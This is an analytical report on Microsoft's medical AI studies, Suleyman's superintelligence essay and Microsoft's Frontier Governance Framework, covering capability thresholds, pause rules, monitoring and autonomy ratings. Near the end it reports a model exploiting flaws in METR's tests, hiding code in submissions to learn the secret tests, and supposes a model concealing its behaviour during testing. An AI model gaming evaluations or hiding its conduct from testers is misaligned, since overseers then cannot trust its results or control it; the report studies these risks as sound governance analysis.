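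In the 2025 study, MAI-DxO running on OpenAI's o3 model diagnosed 79.9% of cases correctly, with tests and visits costing an estimated $2,397 per case. When Nori and colleagues configured it for maximum accuracy, it reached 85.5% at $7,184. A group of American and British doctors averaged 20% at $2,963. Suleyman overstates this comparison in his essay when he writes that human doctors "max out" at about 20%. That figure was an average, and the doctors were generalists, while specialists would ordinarily handle such cases.

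*Science* published a larger study on 22 October 2026, which Microsoft AI announced in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). MAI-DxO got 83% of the very hard cases right, against 36% for physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% against 47%. Park (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, adds that physicians without reference materials got only 22% of the hard cases right. As before, no specialists took part in the study.

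These results are impressive, but the cases were simulated. Microsoft's next study, with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, will involve real patients. KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) describes a test of how well the tool can triage people in emergency waiting rooms. Patients who agree to take part will still get standard care from doctors, and the researchers will compare the AI's recommendations with the doctors'. This arrangement limits the AI's autonomy, and it would work just as well for an AI with knowledge well beyond medicine.

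### What the general-purpose models contribute

Nori and colleagues call MAI-DxO "model-agnostic", meaning it can run on almost any capable language model. They tested it with models from the OpenAI, Gemini, Claude, Grok, DeepSeek and Llama families. These are all general-purpose models that also write code and answer questions about history. Sizov (2026) reports in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* that the best results in the later study came from OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

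The studies also tested several models with a short, plain prompt and no orchestrator, so readers can see how much the medical software adds.

| Underlying model | Cases | Model alone | With MAI-DxO |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Very hard | 78.6% | 79.9%, or 85.5% at maximum accuracy |
| GPT-5 | Very hard | 78.9% | About 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | Very hard | 72% | Almost 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Very hard | 46.4% | Almost 69% |
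| GPT-5.5 | Emergency | About 85% | About 85% |

The orchestrator clearly helps on hard cases. It raised GPT-5.5's score by about 15 points and that of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model, by more than 20. With o3 and GPT-5, it reduced costs more than errors, cutting the cost of a GPT-5 diagnosis by about $3,000 from roughly $8,400. But Gemini 2.5 Flash with the orchestrator still scored about ten points below GPT-5 without it. On the emergency cases, GPT-5.5 did far better than the physicians without the orchestrator. The physician Yusuf Yeşil writes in Yesil (2026), *Microsoft Diagnostic AI Beats Generalists On Hard Cases*, that the underlying models "still do the heavy lifting".

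MAI-DxO therefore restricts a model to asking questions, ordering tests and giving a diagnosis, but only while the model is running inside it. Used elsewhere, the same model can do everything else it learned in training. The restriction may be enough to make a diagnostic tool safe, but it does little about the danger Suleyman describes in his essay, a system that keeps getting smarter than the people in charge of it. The developer has such a model as soon as it is trained, before anyone puts it in a medical product. And if better medical AI depends mainly on better general-purpose models, developers will have to keep building those models.

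The best reply is that MAI-DxO was only a beginning, and that Microsoft is now working on a medical model. Euronews' *Microsoft and Mayo Clinic develop new ‘safe and trusted’ AI for health* (2026) reports that the company announced a joint project with the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, in June 2026. The Mayo Clinic describes the model as "purpose-built for healthcare", contrasts it with general-purpose AI and plans to use it first in its own hospitals. Suleyman expects it in 2027 and hopes it will predict how a patient's medical record is likely to develop. A model trained only on medical records, and only to make such predictions, would be narrow in the sense his argument requires.

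"Purpose-built" could also describe a general-purpose model with extra medical training, and neither company's description makes clear which is meant. A model that talks to doctors and follows their reasoning probably needs broad training. Microsoft AI is also training general-purpose models, including the reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1. Its target in medicine is not especially narrow either, since the company now defines medical superintelligence as outperforming the strongest human-led health systems at reasoning and coordination across every stage of care.

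### How people read the programme

Some readers on AI risk forums thought the essay was an honest attempt to deal with the problem and were surprised that it came from Microsoft. Suleyman's record supports their view, since he was raising these concerns long before ChatGPT made them popular. He also volunteered that control would reduce capability, which would be an odd thing for an executive to tell customers unless he meant it. But even if he is sincere, he could be wrong about whether narrow products make general models safe, and he was presumably just as sincere when he told Axios that Microsoft was pursuing recursive self-improvement.

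Albergotti also believes that the concern is genuine, but he points out that it suits Microsoft's business. Microsoft sells mostly to other companies, which would be content with "average intelligence with superhuman reliability". These customers cannot use AI for critical work if it behaves unpredictably, so they need roughly the control that Suleyman promises. This argument is persuasive up to a point, and it gives Microsoft a reason to keep its promise when safety alone might not be enough. However, customers want a system that makes few mistakes in its assigned task, and such a system can still be hard to shut down. Albergotti also thinks that the unpredictability of today's models is part of what makes them powerful. If so, customers will eventually have to choose between control and ability, and some may prefer ability.

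There is some evidence that "humanist" is marketing, a way for a company that started late to stand out. Sizov reports Suleyman saying that the focus on medicine could distinguish Microsoft from other leading laboratories. The name also lets the company promise superintelligence and offer reassurance at the same time, only weeks after hundreds of prominent people, including the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, had called for a ban on superintelligence. Still, Suleyman's essay gives journalists and employees something to quote if Microsoft later builds the "unbounded" system he rejected, although he did not define "unbounded", which makes it harder to hold him to his position.

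Other critics object to the aim itself. Techno-optimists argue that slowing AI means losing lives it would have saved, and this argument has some force if medical AI is as good as the *Science* study suggests. Suleyman answers that avoiding harm has to come before acceleration. Some readers on the forums were instead troubled by the idea of a very intelligent being that exists only to serve. They worried that "humans matter more than AI" could become an excuse for ignoring the welfare of AI systems, if those systems turn out to have any.

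### Thresholds, tests and who decides

Suleyman writes that the time has come to spell out "very precisely" what kind of superintelligence people should build, but he does not say how much autonomy he considers a high degree, or how broad a system can be before it stops being domain-specific. He also describes no test for whether a superintelligence is humanist.

Suleyman asks who will assess how sure people are that they can keep control, and later who will judge whether developers are working for AI or for humanity, but he answers neither question. He welcomes oversight in general terms without naming an overseer inside or outside Microsoft.

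Readers can hardly expect test protocols in a short essay, and Suleyman presented this one as the start of a longer explanation. But he never mentions the Frontier Governance Framework, which Microsoft had already published, so readers could not tell whether the framework was supposed to enforce the limits he described.

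## How Microsoft's framework takes a model from screening to release

Unlike Suleyman's essay, the Frontier Governance Framework sets out a procedure for recognising a dangerous model and dealing with it. In the February 2026 version, Microsoft screens its most advanced models with general benchmarks and examines the strongest of them for dangerous abilities. It then adds safeguards, tests the model again and sends the results to senior executives, who decide whether to release it. Nearly all of the procedure concerns release, and the commitment to stop developing a model takes up one sentence.

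### Which models Microsoft screens

Microsoft screens any model covered by the frontier-model rules in "applicable laws", citing the EU AI Act, California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act as examples. Whether these laws cover a model depends largely on its training compute. The EU's strictest duties generally start at 10^25 FLOP and California's at 10^26.

Microsoft also screens models, its own or other companies', that it has "substantially" fine-tuned, meaning it has trained them further using more than a third of the compute that went into the base model. If Microsoft does not know how much compute another company used, it assumes 10^25 FLOP, which puts the threshold at about 3.3 × 10^24. For a base model known to have used 6 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is 2 × 10^25, so, oddly, Microsoft could do six times as much fine-tuning before screening that model as it could if the compute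 were unknown.

A third is also a high threshold. A developer can train away a model's refusals with a tiny fraction of the original compute, so the rule can miss fine-tuning that makes an already capable model less safe, even though it covers fine-tuning on a scale that might make a model much more capable. A later rule partly addresses this by requiring Microsoft to reassess some models after "significant" fine-tuning, but it doesn't set a compute figure.

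The framework covers what Microsoft calls first-party frontier model development. It does not cover OpenAI's models, which Microsoft sells through its cloud, unless Microsoft retrains them on the scale just described. Microsoft's general AI governance programme still applies to them.

### The first screening

The leading indicator assessment does not test for dangerous abilities directly. Microsoft instead runs benchmarks for six general abilities that it regards as precursors:

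- general reasoning
- scientific and mathematical reasoning
- reasoning over long texts
- spatial understanding
- autonomy, planning and the use of tools
- advanced software engineering

A model that could run a cyberattack would probably plan and write code well, so a poor score on general benchmarks is some reassurance. As it did in February 2025, Microsoft calls these benchmarks the most useful early sign available and says it intends to move to direct tests of dangerous abilities as those tests mature.

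Microsoft screens a model during pre-training, after pre-training, after post-training and before deployment. Testing during pre-training lets the company pause a run if the model's abilities jump. After these initial screenings, Microsoft repeats the process at least every six months, because better tools can let a model do more even if its weights haven't changed.

The 2026 version adds a step called risk modelling. With help from outside experts, Microsoft works out who might misuse a model, how they would do it, and where they would get stuck. If a model cannot get an attacker past one of these bottlenecks, testers can rule out that scenario early. Microsoft does not explain how a benchmark for spatial understanding, for example, would show whether a model can do this.

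General benchmarks are a poor way to screen specialised models, because a biology model could be dangerous and still score badly on software engineering and long documents. This screening is therefore most likely to wrongly clear the domain-specific systems that Suleyman favours.

### The 70% rule

Microsoft accepts a benchmark for this screening only if the best models "typically" score below 70% on it. The benchmark must also measure an advanced general ability rather than a commercial application such as predicting financial markets. It needs enough questions to average out luck, because a model can answer the same question differently on different runs. If a model has an even chance of getting each of 100 questions right, its score will commonly vary by about five percentage points between runs. With 1,000 questions, the variation falls to about 1.6 points.

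The 70% limit exists because an easy test cannot separate good models from better ones. If the leading models all score 97% or 98%, the remaining errors may come from badly written questions, and a large advance would hardly show. If they score 50%, a better model can still score much higher.

The limit also means that Microsoft has to keep replacing its tests. Suppose the world's best model scores 60% on a programming benchmark and Microsoft's scores 55%. A year later, the best model scores 85% and Microsoft's newest scores 80%. The benchmark no longer qualifies, so Microsoft switches to a harder one, on which the best model scores 45% and its own scores 40%. Microsoft's models have become much more capable, yet their score on the tests in use has fallen by 15 points, and they are still five points behind the leader. Scores on a changing set of tests are useful for comparing a model with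 its rivals but are a poor guide to whether it has become dangerous, because that depends on what the model can do, regardless of how many others can do it.

This weakness mattered a great deal under the February 2025 version. Microsoft sent a model for closer study if it showed "frontier capabilities", which it defined as a significant jump beyond the best existing performance in one of the six abilities, or performance beyond the frontier in most of them. Neither the model in the example nor one that only equalled the best in the world would have qualified, so a company slightly behind its competitors could have gone indefinitely without a deeper assessment.

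The 2026 version still uses "frontier capabilities" as the trigger but no longer defines it. On an ordinary reading, a model that matches the best existing models now qualifies, which would be stricter and more sensible. But Microsoft has not replaced the old definition with a score or margin, so an outsider with all of a model's benchmark results still could not tell whether it should have moved to the next stage.

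### The deeper assessment

The deeper capability assessment covers the five capabilities Microsoft now tracks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; offensive cyberoperations; advanced autonomy; loss of control; and harmful manipulation, which means distorting people's behaviour or beliefs at scale. Microsoft has written thresholds for only the first three.

Testers try to draw out everything the model can do. They may fine-tune it for the dangerous task, set several copies to work together or connect it to whatever tools help most. They should also allow for real attackers with more resources, such as a hostile government that could far outspend a test team. For each test, they have to record their method, their assumptions and any doubts about whether the result is valid.

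Testers may then consider circumstances outside the model, including how much it adds to what people can already get from existing tools and open-weight models, which anyone can download. This is reasonable up to a point, since withholding freely available help achieves little, but it ties Microsoft's ratings to what the least careful developer releases. If a rival released a downloadable model that helped people make weapons, an equally capable Microsoft model would add less danger and might get a lower rating. Testers can also consider "potential system-level mitigations" at this stage, although the resulting score is supposed to describe the model before any mitigation.

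Microsoft rates each capability low, medium, high or critical. For weapons, the rating is medium if the model gives a PhD-level expert some help with a known threat. It is high if the model gives meaningful help to someone with a general scientific education in making a known weapon, or to an expert in making a new one. It is critical if the model makes a known weapon much easier for an unskilled person to build, or helps an expert develop a new and highly dangerous one. In cybersecurity, the rating is high if the model helps an attacker of modest skill carry out highly disruptive attacks, for example by finding chains of previously unknown flaws.

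Microsoft prefers descriptions to numbers because the science of testing is young and the company wants flexibility. But much then depends on how people interpret the word "meaningful". Suppose that in a trial, students with access to the model complete 20% more of a laboratory task than students without it. Two competent teams could disagree about whether that is meaningful, and the framework would not settle the matter.

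### Safeguards and the second rating

Microsoft gives baseline security to every model it screens. Models rated high need enough protection to stop most cybercriminal groups and insiders, including encrypted weights, tight limits on who can access them, and exercises in which a team tries to steal them. For critical models, Microsoft promises its highest level of security but admits that the methods need "further work and investment". They will probably include tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on how quickly data can leave the machines that hold the weights, so that a thief would need a long time to copy such large files. If Microsoft developed a critical model before this security was ready, it would presumably have to stop work on the model because it could not yet deal with the risk of theft.

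To prevent misuse, Microsoft trains models to refuse dangerous requests, tells customers about the models' limits, watches for abuse, and can release a model to a few trusted users first. Testers then rate the model again, and it can go forward only if every rating is low or medium.

The second rating differs from the first because refusal training changes what users can get from a model but leaves its underlying ability in place. Microsoft's description of a low weapons rating includes a model that "does not respond" to questions about weapons, so a model could be able to design a new pathogen and still be rated low. That is a fair way to judge a product that runs on Microsoft's own servers, where the company controls the safeguards, but it would be a poor way to judge the danger if someone stole the weights, because a thief could train the refusals away. Microsoft allows for this by basing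 security on the rating *before* mitigation, which is one of the better features of the design.

Refusing harmful requests doesn't stop a model that acts on its own initiative. Monitoring could help, but most of the safeguards Microsoft lists are meant to stop people from misusing a model, whereas Suleyman talks mainly about AI that escapes human control.

### Who approves a release

The results and a recommendation go to the "Executive Officers responsible for Microsoft's AI governance program (or their delegates)". Staff have to argue that safeguards have reduced the model's risk to low or medium, that its benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that Microsoft can release it securely. The officers make the final decision. They must also judge whether staff made a good-faith attempt to find out what the model can do, so they share responsibility if the testing was half-hearted.

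Microsoft does not name these officers. Brad Smith and Kevin Scott are the most likely candidates, since Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) shows them still leading the Responsible AI Council, which holds quarterly oversight meetings. But the company has not publicly linked the council to the officers in the framework, and a delegate could be much more junior. Natasha Crampton, the Chief Responsible AI Officer, reviews changes to the framework itself. Internal auditors and the board also have oversight, and employees can report concerns anonymously.

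The framework gives Suleyman's office no role. This is mostly a good thing, because people who have spent a year and a great deal of money on a model should not be the ones to approve it. But it also means Suleyman has made promises about decisions that the framework assigns to other people. As head of Microsoft AI, he can presumably cancel his own team's projects. But if he thought a model was unsafe and the officers disagreed, the framework gives him no way to block its release.

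### What changed between the two versions

| | February 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models screened | Models built for or expected to have frontier capabilities, or pre-trained with more than 10^26 FLOP | Models covered by frontier-model laws, or fine-tuned with more than a third of the base model's compute |
| Tracked capabilities | Three | Five |
| Screening before release | At three points | At four, with one added after post-training |
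| Repeat of the deeper assessment | At least every six months | After "material changes" |
| Outside testers | "As appropriate" | As suits the risk, with the choice made by staff independent of the model's developers |
| Automated monitoring of chains of thought | Given as an example | Not mentioned |
| Review of the framework | Every six months | At least every twelve months |
| Publication of changes | On adoption, "where appropriate" | Within 30 days, if material |

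The new scope rule is firmer in that it uses a legal definition, which does not depend on what Microsoft's staff expect. Under the old rule, Microsoft screened a model below the compute limit only if its staff were aiming for frontier capabilities or expected them. The EU's compute limit is also a tenth of Microsoft's old one. But the new rule may miss a model whose developers set out to match the best models with unusually little compute. The old rule would have covered such a model, and Microsoft particularly wants models that are cheap to run. The scope now also depends on legislators, so if the EU narrows its rules, Microsoft's framework could narrow too, even if the company doesn't change the text.

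Adding a test after post-training is a clear improvement, because models gain much of their skill at reasoning and using tools at that stage. The longer list of capabilities is a smaller improvement as long as two of its entries have no thresholds.

The most worrying change is to the deeper assessment, which Microsoft used to promise to repeat at least every six months. It will now do so only if the risk from a released model changes materially, for instance because customers gain the ability to fine-tune it. But people often discover new uses for an unchanged model, and regular testing can reveal them. The six-monthly screening may catch some of these cases, but it relies on general benchmarks, such as mathematics tests, and a new way to get weapons advice from a model would not affect those scores. In its change log, Microsoft attributes the new schedule to "emerging industry standards".

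In its transparency report, Microsoft writes that the 2026 changes "do not reflect shifts in operational policy". If so, staff either still repeat the deeper assessment every six months, though the company no longer promises it, or never did so routinely. The second is quite possible and fairly innocent, because Microsoft had few frontier models of its own to reassess that year. Either way, Microsoft can more easily skip these assessments now that it no longer promises them.

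The rules on outside testers have improved. Internal experts who did not work on the model now decide whether to bring in outsiders, and Microsoft will disclose, "where applicable", how far outsiders took part. However, outsiders may only get to review tests that Microsoft has already run. The framework also stops short of the disclosure to third parties that Suleyman described to Herrera, because Microsoft decides who sees what. In practice, Microsoft may give outsiders more access than the framework requires. It reports that in the past year it worked with ten outside firms on general AI risks, and with eight firms and government institutes on severe ones such as biological weapons. It also has testing agreements with the American and British governments' AI institutes. These figures cover Microsoft's AI work as a whole, so they do not show how much testing any one frontier model received.

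Microsoft removed the 2025 version's mention of automated monitoring of a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Such monitoring can show, before a model acts, that it is planning something its operators would not want. Microsoft had offered it only as an example of what it might use "as appropriate", so the removal breaks no promise, and the company may still monitor models in this way. The removal is still a pity, because few of the framework's measures were so well suited to a model that acts against its developers' wishes. It also came three months after Suleyman argued that people must be able to control models in words they understand. In the same passage, Microsoft added more detail on what happens after something goes wrong, including investigations and reports to the authorities.

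Microsoft now reviews the framework once a year instead of twice, which slightly weakens it because the field moves so fast. The promise to publish material changes within 30 days slightly strengthens it, since Microsoft previously published them at its own discretion. California's law probably explains both changes. The law requires a review at least once a year and publication of any "material modification" within 30 days, with a justification, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). Neither the law nor Microsoft defines "material".

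### The pause clause and Suleyman's pledge

Under both versions of the framework, if Microsoft identifies "a risk we cannot sufficiently mitigate," it will pause development and deployment until mitigation practices have improved enough to address the risk.

Suleyman's pledge to Bloomberg in December 2025 sounds similar but uses a different test. A year later he gave a shorter version on *The Axios Show*, as Slupski (2026) reported in the International Business Times: "If we can't align it, we should not build it." He added that in that case "we should stop entirely."

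| | Pause clause | Pledge of December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a halt | Microsoft identifies a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate | A system has the potential to "run away from us" |
| Dangers covered | Any risk found under the framework, including weapons and cyberattacks | Loss of control |
| Who decides | Nobody named | "We" |
| What ends the halt | Mitigations that meet the risk | Proof that the system will remain safe |

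The pledge and the pause clause differ mainly in what they require when the risk is uncertain. For example, Microsoft could be halfway through training a model that plans unusually well and has hidden what it was doing in a few tests, but testers cannot reproduce the behaviour reliably or agree on its cause. Under the pledge, Microsoft should stop, because the system might have the potential to escape control and nobody has proved otherwise. The pause clause applies only once somebody concludes that there is a risk and that Microsoft cannot deal with it, so training can continue if the testers have only a suspicion. Microsoft has also not yet written a threshold for loss of control that testers could use to assess that suspicion.

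The framework also requires less proof of safety than the pledge does. Microsoft does not define "sufficiently", but the sentence follows the rule that ratings must come down to low or medium, so the word presumably means a low or medium rating. A medium rating falls well short of proving that a model is safe. The officers who approve a release also weigh the model's benefits against its remaining risk, which the pledge does not allow.

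The framework gives the Executive Officers the decision on release, but neither text specifies who would decide to pause development. This is a serious omission, because stopping a large training run would waste expensive computing time and delay products, so a manager who suspected a problem would have good reason to wait for somebody else to act. Suleyman is the obvious person to keep his own promise, since he is in charge of the training, but Microsoft has not put that in writing.

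The pause clause has advantages over the pledge. It covers a wider range of dangers, and Microsoft has adopted it as policy, so a breach could have legal consequences in California. It also describes something a company could do, while the pledge requires a proof that nobody knows how to give. The December 2026 version is more practical because "if we can't align it" doesn't mention proof. But it is less clear who "we" are, and Slupski presents it as advice to companies in general.

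### Models that Microsoft uses only internally

A company can use a powerful model internally for months without selling it, for example to write software or help with AI research. If AI begins to improve itself, it will probably do so first during this internal use, so it matters whether the framework applies before a model has customers.

Parts of Microsoft's framework clearly apply while a model is still in development. Microsoft screens models during training, protects their weights from the start, and promises to pause development as well as deployment. But the other steps are tied to deployment. Models rated high or critical need further safeguards "prior to deployment", and the officers' approval is also for deployment. Microsoft does not define "deployment". If it means only release to customers, thousands of Microsoft engineers could use a model rated critical before anyone had to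 approve it.

Microsoft uses the word "deploy" more broadly elsewhere. Its transparency report describes rules for deploying other companies' AI applications "for internal and external use". If the framework uses the word in the same sense, Microsoft would need to approve a model before giving it to its own engineers. That is the better reading, but Microsoft could have made it clear by adding a sentence to the framework.

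DLA Piper explains that California's law requires a framework to describe how the developer manages catastrophic risk from using a model internally, including the risk that the model gets around its overseers. The February 2026 version of Microsoft's framework has no passage on this, although Microsoft could argue that its general procedure covers it. Large developers must also send a state agency their assessments of the risk from internal use, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). A bill analysis from the California Legislature records that lawmakers removed these assessments from the public disclosure rules, and that the summaries sent to the state are confidential.

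## What the framework says about autonomous and self-improving AI

Suleyman's warnings are mostly about AI that acts on its own and AI that improves itself. Microsoft's framework covers both under "advanced autonomy", which means a model's ability to complete expert-level tasks on its own, including AI research and development. Microsoft divides this ability into four levels, which it left unchanged in the February 2026 revision.

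| Rating | What the model can do on its own | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A few basic tasks, such as software tasks that take a person less than an hour | Microsoft's general AI rules |
| Medium | More complex tasks, such as software tasks worth a few hours of a person's work, but with a person stepping in to fix complex errors or deal with a changed environment | Microsoft's general AI rules |
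| High | Either a range of generalist tasks worth several days of a person's work, including recovery from complex errors, or the vast majority of coding tasks at expert level | Further review and mitigations |
| Critical | All of AI research and development, at a fraction of the cost of human labour, which greatly speeds it up | Further review and mitigations |

The framework forbids neither a model that can do several days of office work nor one that can run AI research without people. Microsoft must reduce the risk from either model to low or medium before releasing it, and if it can't, the pause clause applies. Microsoft promises tighter security for the weights of the second model, which the framework rates as critical.

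Only the critical level mentions AI research, so a model that does most but not all of that research has no level of its own. Five of the other companies METR compared in December 2025 (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic and Amazon) track AI research as a separate danger, so they can rate it independently of other abilities. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three GPT-5.6 models as "High" for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk, but below "High" for AI self-improvement.

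The levels also leave a gap between "a few hours" and "multiple days", so a model that can finish a ten-hour task fits neither the medium level nor the high one. Microsoft does not specify how often a model has to succeed before testers conclude that it "can" do something.

### What could lower an autonomy rating

Refusal training can lower a model's weapons rating. Autonomy is harder to reduce because it consists of doing ordinary, mostly harmless work for a long time.

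None of Microsoft's four main safety mitigations does much to limit a model's ability to work autonomously. Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't stop it from doing long, harmless tasks such as repairing a large program. Microsoft could train it to refuse any task longer than a few hours, but few customers would want such a model. Guidance for customers doesn't change what the model can do. Monitoring for abuse might catch an agent that is doing damage, but probably only after the damage has started. A phased release limits how many people have the model, but those people can still let it work alone for days.

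Under Microsoft's framework, testers deciding on a rating may take into account "potential system-level mitigations", meaning limits in the software around the model. For example, a coding agent could work on a copy of a company's code, with no internet access and no passwords for the live system, and stop every two hours for a person to check its work. The model might be capable of a week's work, but the product would do only a few hours at a time, which is roughly the medium level. Suleyman now also uses "containment" to mean these kinds of limits. Microsoft probably intends them to count, because without them it could hardly ever release a model with high autonomy.

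However, the framework does not list any of these limits among its safety mitigations, so it sets no minimum that an agent must meet. The limits are also part of the product, not the model. If Microsoft sells the same model to outside developers, those developers choose its tools and permissions, so a medium rating based on a tightly restricted product would be of little use to them. New permissions could count as a material change that requires a new assessment, but both of Microsoft's examples of such changes concern fine-tuning.

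Human approval also becomes less useful with repetition. A person who has approved fifty harmless steps may not read the next one carefully, and approving steps without thinking about them gives people little control over the agent.

### How long a task AI can finish alone

The usual measure of autonomy is METR's time horizon, which, like Microsoft's table, is expressed in human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR first estimates, mostly by timing people, how long a human expert takes on each of a set of tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from how long the task takes a human. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time.

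A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person about two hours. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a supervisor may have much less time to intervene than Microsoft's "few hours of human labor" suggests.

On 20 November 2026, METR updated its measurements with results on AI research abilities, published in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), based on a report by The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of these tasks doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year, the longest Microsoft can go between reviews of its framework, so a model could pass from the medium level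 to the high one between two reviews.

The exact figure is uncertain, partly because the human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's earlier analysis and found that the doubling time barely changed, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That would turn a horizon of one 40-hour week into 17 or 92 hours. Even 17 hours is two full working days, so this problem alone would not move a model out of Microsoft's high level.

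The time a task takes a human is also a poor guide to how difficult very short tasks are for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take them thirty, but it rose fairly steadily outside that range. This finding favors Microsoft's table, because the table's boundaries all lie above thirty minutes.

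Cheating causes a bigger problem. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited flaws in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. On one task it hid code in its trial submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. The result depends almost entirely on how testers treat these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
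|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. It normally counts cheating as failure, which is sensible for finding out whether a model can do the work. But a safety team that does the same could give a model a lower autonomy rating because it cheats more, even though cheating is a good reason to supervise it more closely. Microsoft's framework does not specify which method testers should use.

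### Performance on real work

METR's tasks have clearer instructions than most jobs, and a computer can check the answers to most of them. The people whose times set the human baseline are closer to new hires than to experienced staff. Results from inside companies are much less impressive.

OpenAI measured its own agents in the November instalment of *Research acceleration* (2026). According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a trained model. The writer and investor Ramez Naam used internal data from OpenAI and Google to calculate the length of task their agents finish 80% of the time. According to Faisal, he arrived at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*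 (Naam, 2026) reports that estimates based on METR's chart are 33 times longer than the figure for OpenAI and 41 times longer than the figure for Google.

The gap is partly about reliability. On the kind of curve METR uses, the odds of success fall by a fixed proportion each time a task doubles in length. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of completing a 40-hour task, and each doubling cuts the odds by about 30%. To reach 80% success, or odds of four to one, the task has to be one-sixteenth as long, or two and a half hours. The same model therefore has high autonomy if "can" means succeeding half the time, but medium autonomy if it means succeeding 80% of the time.

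But reliability doesn't explain all of it, because Naam compares figures at the same 80% success rate. Real work is messier, and some of the tasks employees set may be impossible, an objection Naam discusses. Models also do worse when the work needs judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models are improving at this task, though. METR placed Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below" it.

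### Rating a hypothetical model

Suppose Microsoft trains a model as capable as the best public models of November 2026. The first screening identifies it as a frontier model, so testers must rate its autonomy. The available measurements suggest different ratings.

| Measurement | Result | Level it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks, as Faisal reports | About a working week | High |
| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, with cheating as failure | 11.3 hours | Between medium and high |
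| OpenAI's research tasks, as Udinmwen reports | 46% of those lasting two to four hours | Medium |
| Real work at OpenAI with 80% success, by Naam's estimate | About 16 minutes | Low |

A strict tester could argue for the medium level. One way to reach the high level is to complete the vast majority of coding tasks as well as an expert, and a model that fails three-quarters of the inference tasks does not meet that standard. The other way is to complete several days' worth of "generalist" work. METR's long tasks are mostly technical, and models do worse on ordinary office work. The research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work, and none of the models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*.

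High is still the better rating. Testers are looking for the most a model can do, so its best performance with good tools should count for more than its average performance on employees' requests. The high level also requires only "a range" of long tasks, which a model can meet while failing many others. METR found a similar pattern in an older model, GPT-5, which had a time horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model that can sometimes finish a week's work alone is also clearly beyond the medium level.

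It would not be critical. METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not fully automate AI research, and newer models still struggle to design research that experts find useful.

Microsoft would then have to bring the rating down to medium before release. But similar models would already be on sale, so staff could argue that this one adds little autonomy beyond them, and that limits on its permissions deal with what it does add. The executives would probably accept this argument, even if the model was more autonomous than anything Microsoft had sold before, and in many cases they might be right to.

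### Suleyman's line and Microsoft's

Suleyman describes a kind of system that nobody should build. Microsoft's framework describes levels of performance, and the higher ones lead to a review.

| | Suleyman's public position | The framework |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | Rejects "high degrees of autonomy", without a measure | Several days' work brings a high rating and a review |
| Asking permission | Seems to object to AI that acts without it | No level depends on it |
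| Choosing its own goals | Developers should approach this with caution and more audits | No autonomy level mentions it |
| Improving AI | Rejects endless improvement, but says Microsoft is pursuing self-improvement | Full automation of AI research is critical, but not forbidden |
| Telling the public | Developers should declare how close they are to dangerous capabilities | Microsoft promises to publish a model's risk classification |

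Two imaginary models show how much the first three rows differ. The first can complete a month-long programming project, but it works only on what its owner assigns and asks before spending money or publishing anything. The second can manage only half-hour tasks, but it chooses them itself and rents its own servers with money it has earned. On the autonomy table, the first rates at least high and the second low. Suleyman would surely worry more about the second, because it resembles the "silicon species" he has warned about.

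Microsoft's approach has some merit, because a weak model with its own goals can't do much damage, and testers can measure task length far more easily than they can establish whether a model has goals. But the table would miss an early warning that Suleyman considers important. The framework's separate category for loss of control would be a better place for the second model, though Microsoft has not yet written levels for that category.

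The two positions also apply at different times. Someone who accepts Suleyman's position can reject a project before training starts. The framework's tests begin during training, when Microsoft has already decided what to build and spent part of the money. The pause clause could still lead to the result Suleyman wants, since an "unbounded" system would be very hard to bring down to medium risk.

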